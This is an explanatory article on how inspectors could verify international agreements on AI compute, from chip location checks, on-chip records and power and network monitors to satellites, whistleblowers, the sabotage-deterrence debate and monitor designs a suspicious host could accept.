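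*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. An inspector has to confirm four things: that the host (the state or company under inspection) really ran the jobs it declared, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that it ran nothing else on the same chips, and that it has no hidden clusters. A host that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these four checks. The proposals cover thousands of AI chips running for months, not small projects.

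Much of this research assumes that the host wants the checks to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under assumptions that IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, describes as pessimistic about both technology and politics. A state that had walled off its clusters for fear of sabotage would be one of the harder cases.

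### Location checks and the American bills

A trusted computer at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as new but not invasive. The method would detect smuggling rather than prevent it, and governments could use it on exports to gain experience for a later AI agreement.

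American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Location signals are one way to meet the requirement, but "periodic" audits could be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections work only if they come at random or at very short notice. In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three chip security bills that Congress was considering for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December.

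The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both Foster and the industry have a stake in whether the bill is seen as practical.

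Even if the bill passes, it will not put location checks in chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. The checks also fail behind an air gap, because the chip can't respond to the signals. The host could let inspectors put the timing computer inside the building, but it would then have a foreign device next to its cluster. The bill may even encourage separation, since Chinese regulators have already cited American proposals for location checks as a reason to question Nvidia.

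### Records that a chip keeps about itself

Chips could also record what they do. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved firmware and operating software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let an inspector test a model without the inspector seeing its weights or the host seeing the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

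Baker and colleagues think such records could eventually be the most precise evidence available, but they expect skilled attackers to get past the protections in current chips. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and they estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

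Chinese chips could have these features too, since Huawei has also announced or built a form of Confidential Computing. But American inspectors would have to rely on records from chips that the Chinese government could have told Huawei to alter. The Chinese government would have the same reason to distrust Nvidia's chips.

### Monitors outside the chip

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this problem. A network monitor can copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and a sensor can record how much electricity the chips use. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match. They also check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. If a host is secretly training a second model, its declared jobs will appear to run too slowly or use too much power.

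These methods have wide margins of error. The most precise version needs a device for nearly every chip, or millions in total. Network monitors are useless if the host encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. Unfamiliar domestic chips would make the readings harder to interpret, because inspectors would need to know how much power such a chip should use for a given job.

Isolation from the internet is less of an obstacle to monitoring an agreement, because the monitors sit inside the building and a cluster with few outside connections has fewer cables for them to watch. But an air-gapped cluster also sends its results out on drives, much as Natanz exchanged files with its contractors, so inspectors would also have to check what people carry in and out.

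### What outsiders could still see

Satellites can observe a site without the host's permission. Epoch AI used them to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, but the top of its range was about four times the bottom, too wide to show whether a host has kept to a limit. An image also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The host could hide a site underground or under water, or spread the work over many small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects large clusters to be known under an agreement, but small secret ones might not be.

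Inspectors could look for hidden clusters more reliably by tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard. When a country imports its chips, foreign makers know roughly how many they sold, even if smugglers hide where some of them went. A domestic factory leaves no such records abroad. Unless inspectors were allowed inside, foreign governments couldn't count the chips it made, just as the IAEA could no longer count Iran's centrifuge rotors after losing its cameras at Karaj. Losing this count is probably the most serious way a switch to domestic chips would weaken monitoring.

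On-site inspection is the simplest remedy but also the easiest to refuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and look for hidden rooms, but they can't tell what a rack is computing by looking at it.

The remaining source of information is the people who work at a walled-off cluster. Inspectors could interview staff or run a formal programme for whistleblowers, and national intelligence services could recruit sources or intercept messages. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national services rather than through its own work. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

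Secrecy reduces the number of people who know enough to report a violation. Suppose each person who knows about one has a 0.5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one report that year is about 92 per cent. With 20, it is under 10 per cent. AI that takes over engineers' work would shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to include regular meetings between staff and inspectors, but a security service like Iran's could easily treat such a meeting as spying.

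The table compares the effects of the three kinds of separation. The entries are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Domestic chips | Isolated network | Strict secrecy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location signals | Lost unless the maker adds them | Lost | Lost | Foreign sellers' records of earlier exports |
| Usage records in chips | Hard for foreigners to trust | Someone must carry them out | Lost | Almost nothing |
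| Network monitors | Harder to interpret | Fewer cables to watch | Lost | Traffic outside the site |
| Power sensors | Harder to interpret | Little effect | Lost | Rough estimates from cooling and power lines |
| On-site inspection | Little effect on counting chips | Little effect | Lost | The outside of the building |
| Satellite images | Harder to convert into computing power | No effect | Weaker if the host hides or splits its sites | Large buildings, cooling units, construction |
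| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Fewer foreign suppliers to ask | Harder to hack | Fewer people know, and they fear punishment | Defectors, builders, intercepted messages |

Inspectors could therefore still learn a good deal about a cluster that used domestic chips and an isolated network, provided the host let them in. Strict secrecy would hinder monitoring much more.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

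A host that fears sabotage has good reason to keep inspectors' devices out. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network monitor or power sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both countries could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Iran had none, and its declared plants were bombed.

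Some strategists see the vulnerability of AI clusters as useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the possibility that one country will build AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, and use it to dominate everyone else. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would try to disable the project first, through covert sabotage like Stuxnet, open cyber attacks or, in the end, bombing. If every government expects this, none should gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers threats of sabotage a possible default between rival states.

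Hendrycks and colleagues don't want governments to rely on threats alone. They propose agreements not to fortify AI projects, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary data centres, eventually with the help of AI. They think the threat of attack gives a government the leverage to demand those inspections.

Critics answer that a threatened state would hide its work instead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest that the United States could respond by protecting its projects, making their progress hard to judge, and threatening massive retaliation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that each side would have reason to spread false information that understates its progress. A rival that couldn't judge this progress accurately might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous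 one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development, considers the argument circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to punish a rival for crossing a line, but the threat isn't credible if the government can't already see whether the rival has crossed it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival, since developers can restore a saved copy of a model and even Stuxnet broke only a fraction of its targets. The paper recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor.

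Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a race to build such AI would tempt rivals to attack whether or not anyone adopted their plan. Big data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and hardening them would take money and time from research, which would slow a racing state even if nobody attacked it. If the state hardened its projects anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. They also argue that governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one.

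The point about cost is convincing as long as the largest models need enormous sites. The inference about intentions is much weaker, because a frightened government and an aggressive one would both bury their clusters. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran responded to repeated attacks by digging deeper and, after the 2025 bombing, by keeping inspectors out of its enrichment plants. Iran's response fits the critics' prediction better, though Iran is only one case and China would have far more power to retaliate.

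Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that anyone who favours it should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But models that are easier for a rival government to inspect may also be easier for others to steal. Delaney puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay AI by at least six months at only about 25 per cent. He multiplies his estimates of the chances that China would expect to lose nearly all its power (70 per cent), would then act (60 per cent) and would make the United States back down (60 per cent).

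### Monitors that a suspicious host could accept

Engineers have proposed ways to make a monitoring device safe for the host and still useful to the inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that all countries use one simple, openly published design, perhaps developed jointly. The host would watch the devices being made, scan them, and take some apart. The inspector would put them in cases that reveal tampering and return at random times to check them.

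Alternatively, the host could build the devices and the inspector could authenticate them. The inspector would compare some of them with the agreed design, then add a seal and a secret key with which each device signs its readings. The host would have less to fear from foreign parts, but it could build in a way to fake the readings. An open design doesn't rule this out, because the finished chip may differ from the drawings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

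Taking devices apart is the most thorough check, but it destroys them, so the host can examine only a sample. Suppose a foreign supplier has altered 5 of 100 monitors, and the host examines 20 that it has picked at random after delivery. It misses the sabotage only if all five altered devices are among the 80 it leaves alone:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The host therefore has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. To raise this to 95 per cent, it would have to take apart 45 of the 100. If its engineers recognised an altered device only half the time, the chance from examining 20 would be about 41 per cent.

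A smaller share of a large order needs to be examined, as long as the share of altered devices stays the same. With 5 per cent of 10,000 monitors altered, examining 59 is enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But if a saboteur needs only five bad devices in the whole order, a check of 20 would miss them all about 99 times out of 100. Random sampling therefore protects well against widespread tampering but poorly against one altered monitor in a critical place. It is still better than what Iran got after the attack on Karaj, when the IAEA lent it a single sample camera.

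A host can also limit what a monitor can receive. A data diode is a one-way link, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A monitor at the transmitting end can send readings out but cannot receive commands through that link. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using such diodes to protect AI models from foreign governments, and says that companies could build these data centres today with proven technology.

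The diode would stop an enemy from triggering hidden code in thousands of monitors at once, but it would not stop a timer already inside them from doing so. The host would also have to check that the outgoing readings contained only what it had agreed to share. The drawback for the inspector is that someone would have to visit the site whenever a monitor needed a software repair.

Cankaya and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a gateway that would handle all traffic into and out of a cluster. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message where the host could hide information, including the message's timing, using random numbers that both sides contribute to. It then computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes but doesn't reveal it. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the content. A passive splitter, which divides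 the light in a fibre, gives the host an exact copy of everything the inspector receives.

Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching content in a separate secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks will include at least one misreported record about 96 per cent of the time. Neither side has to trust a processor the other made, which removes one of the main obstacles to monitoring between countries that suspect each other's chips.

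The gateway makes it hard to send the results of secret computing out by cable, but it doesn't prevent the computing itself. Inspectors would still have to look for other cables and for people carrying drives out. Because all the cluster's traffic runs through the gateway, a fault or sabotage could also cut the cluster off, which a simple power sensor could not do. Nobody has built such a gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

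| Remedy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Escorted inspectors and tamper-evident cameras | In use for nuclear inspections |
| One-way data links | Available, but their use in AI monitors is a proposal |
| Tests that don't reveal the model | Tried in a British pilot, on chips that skilled attackers could probably break |
| Taking apart a random sample | Sound in principle, but no AI agreement uses it |
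| Open or jointly built monitors | Proposal |
| Host-built monitors that the inspector authenticates | Proposal |
| Gateway that sends only hashes | Detailed design, not built |

Even the first of these would need adapting to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that the strictest level of AI auditing, which combines short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of hardware, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to rely mainly on satellites, visiting inspectors and people willing to talk. A secretive host can shut out the inspectors and frighten its staff into silence, and the devices that might reassure it still have to be built and tested.
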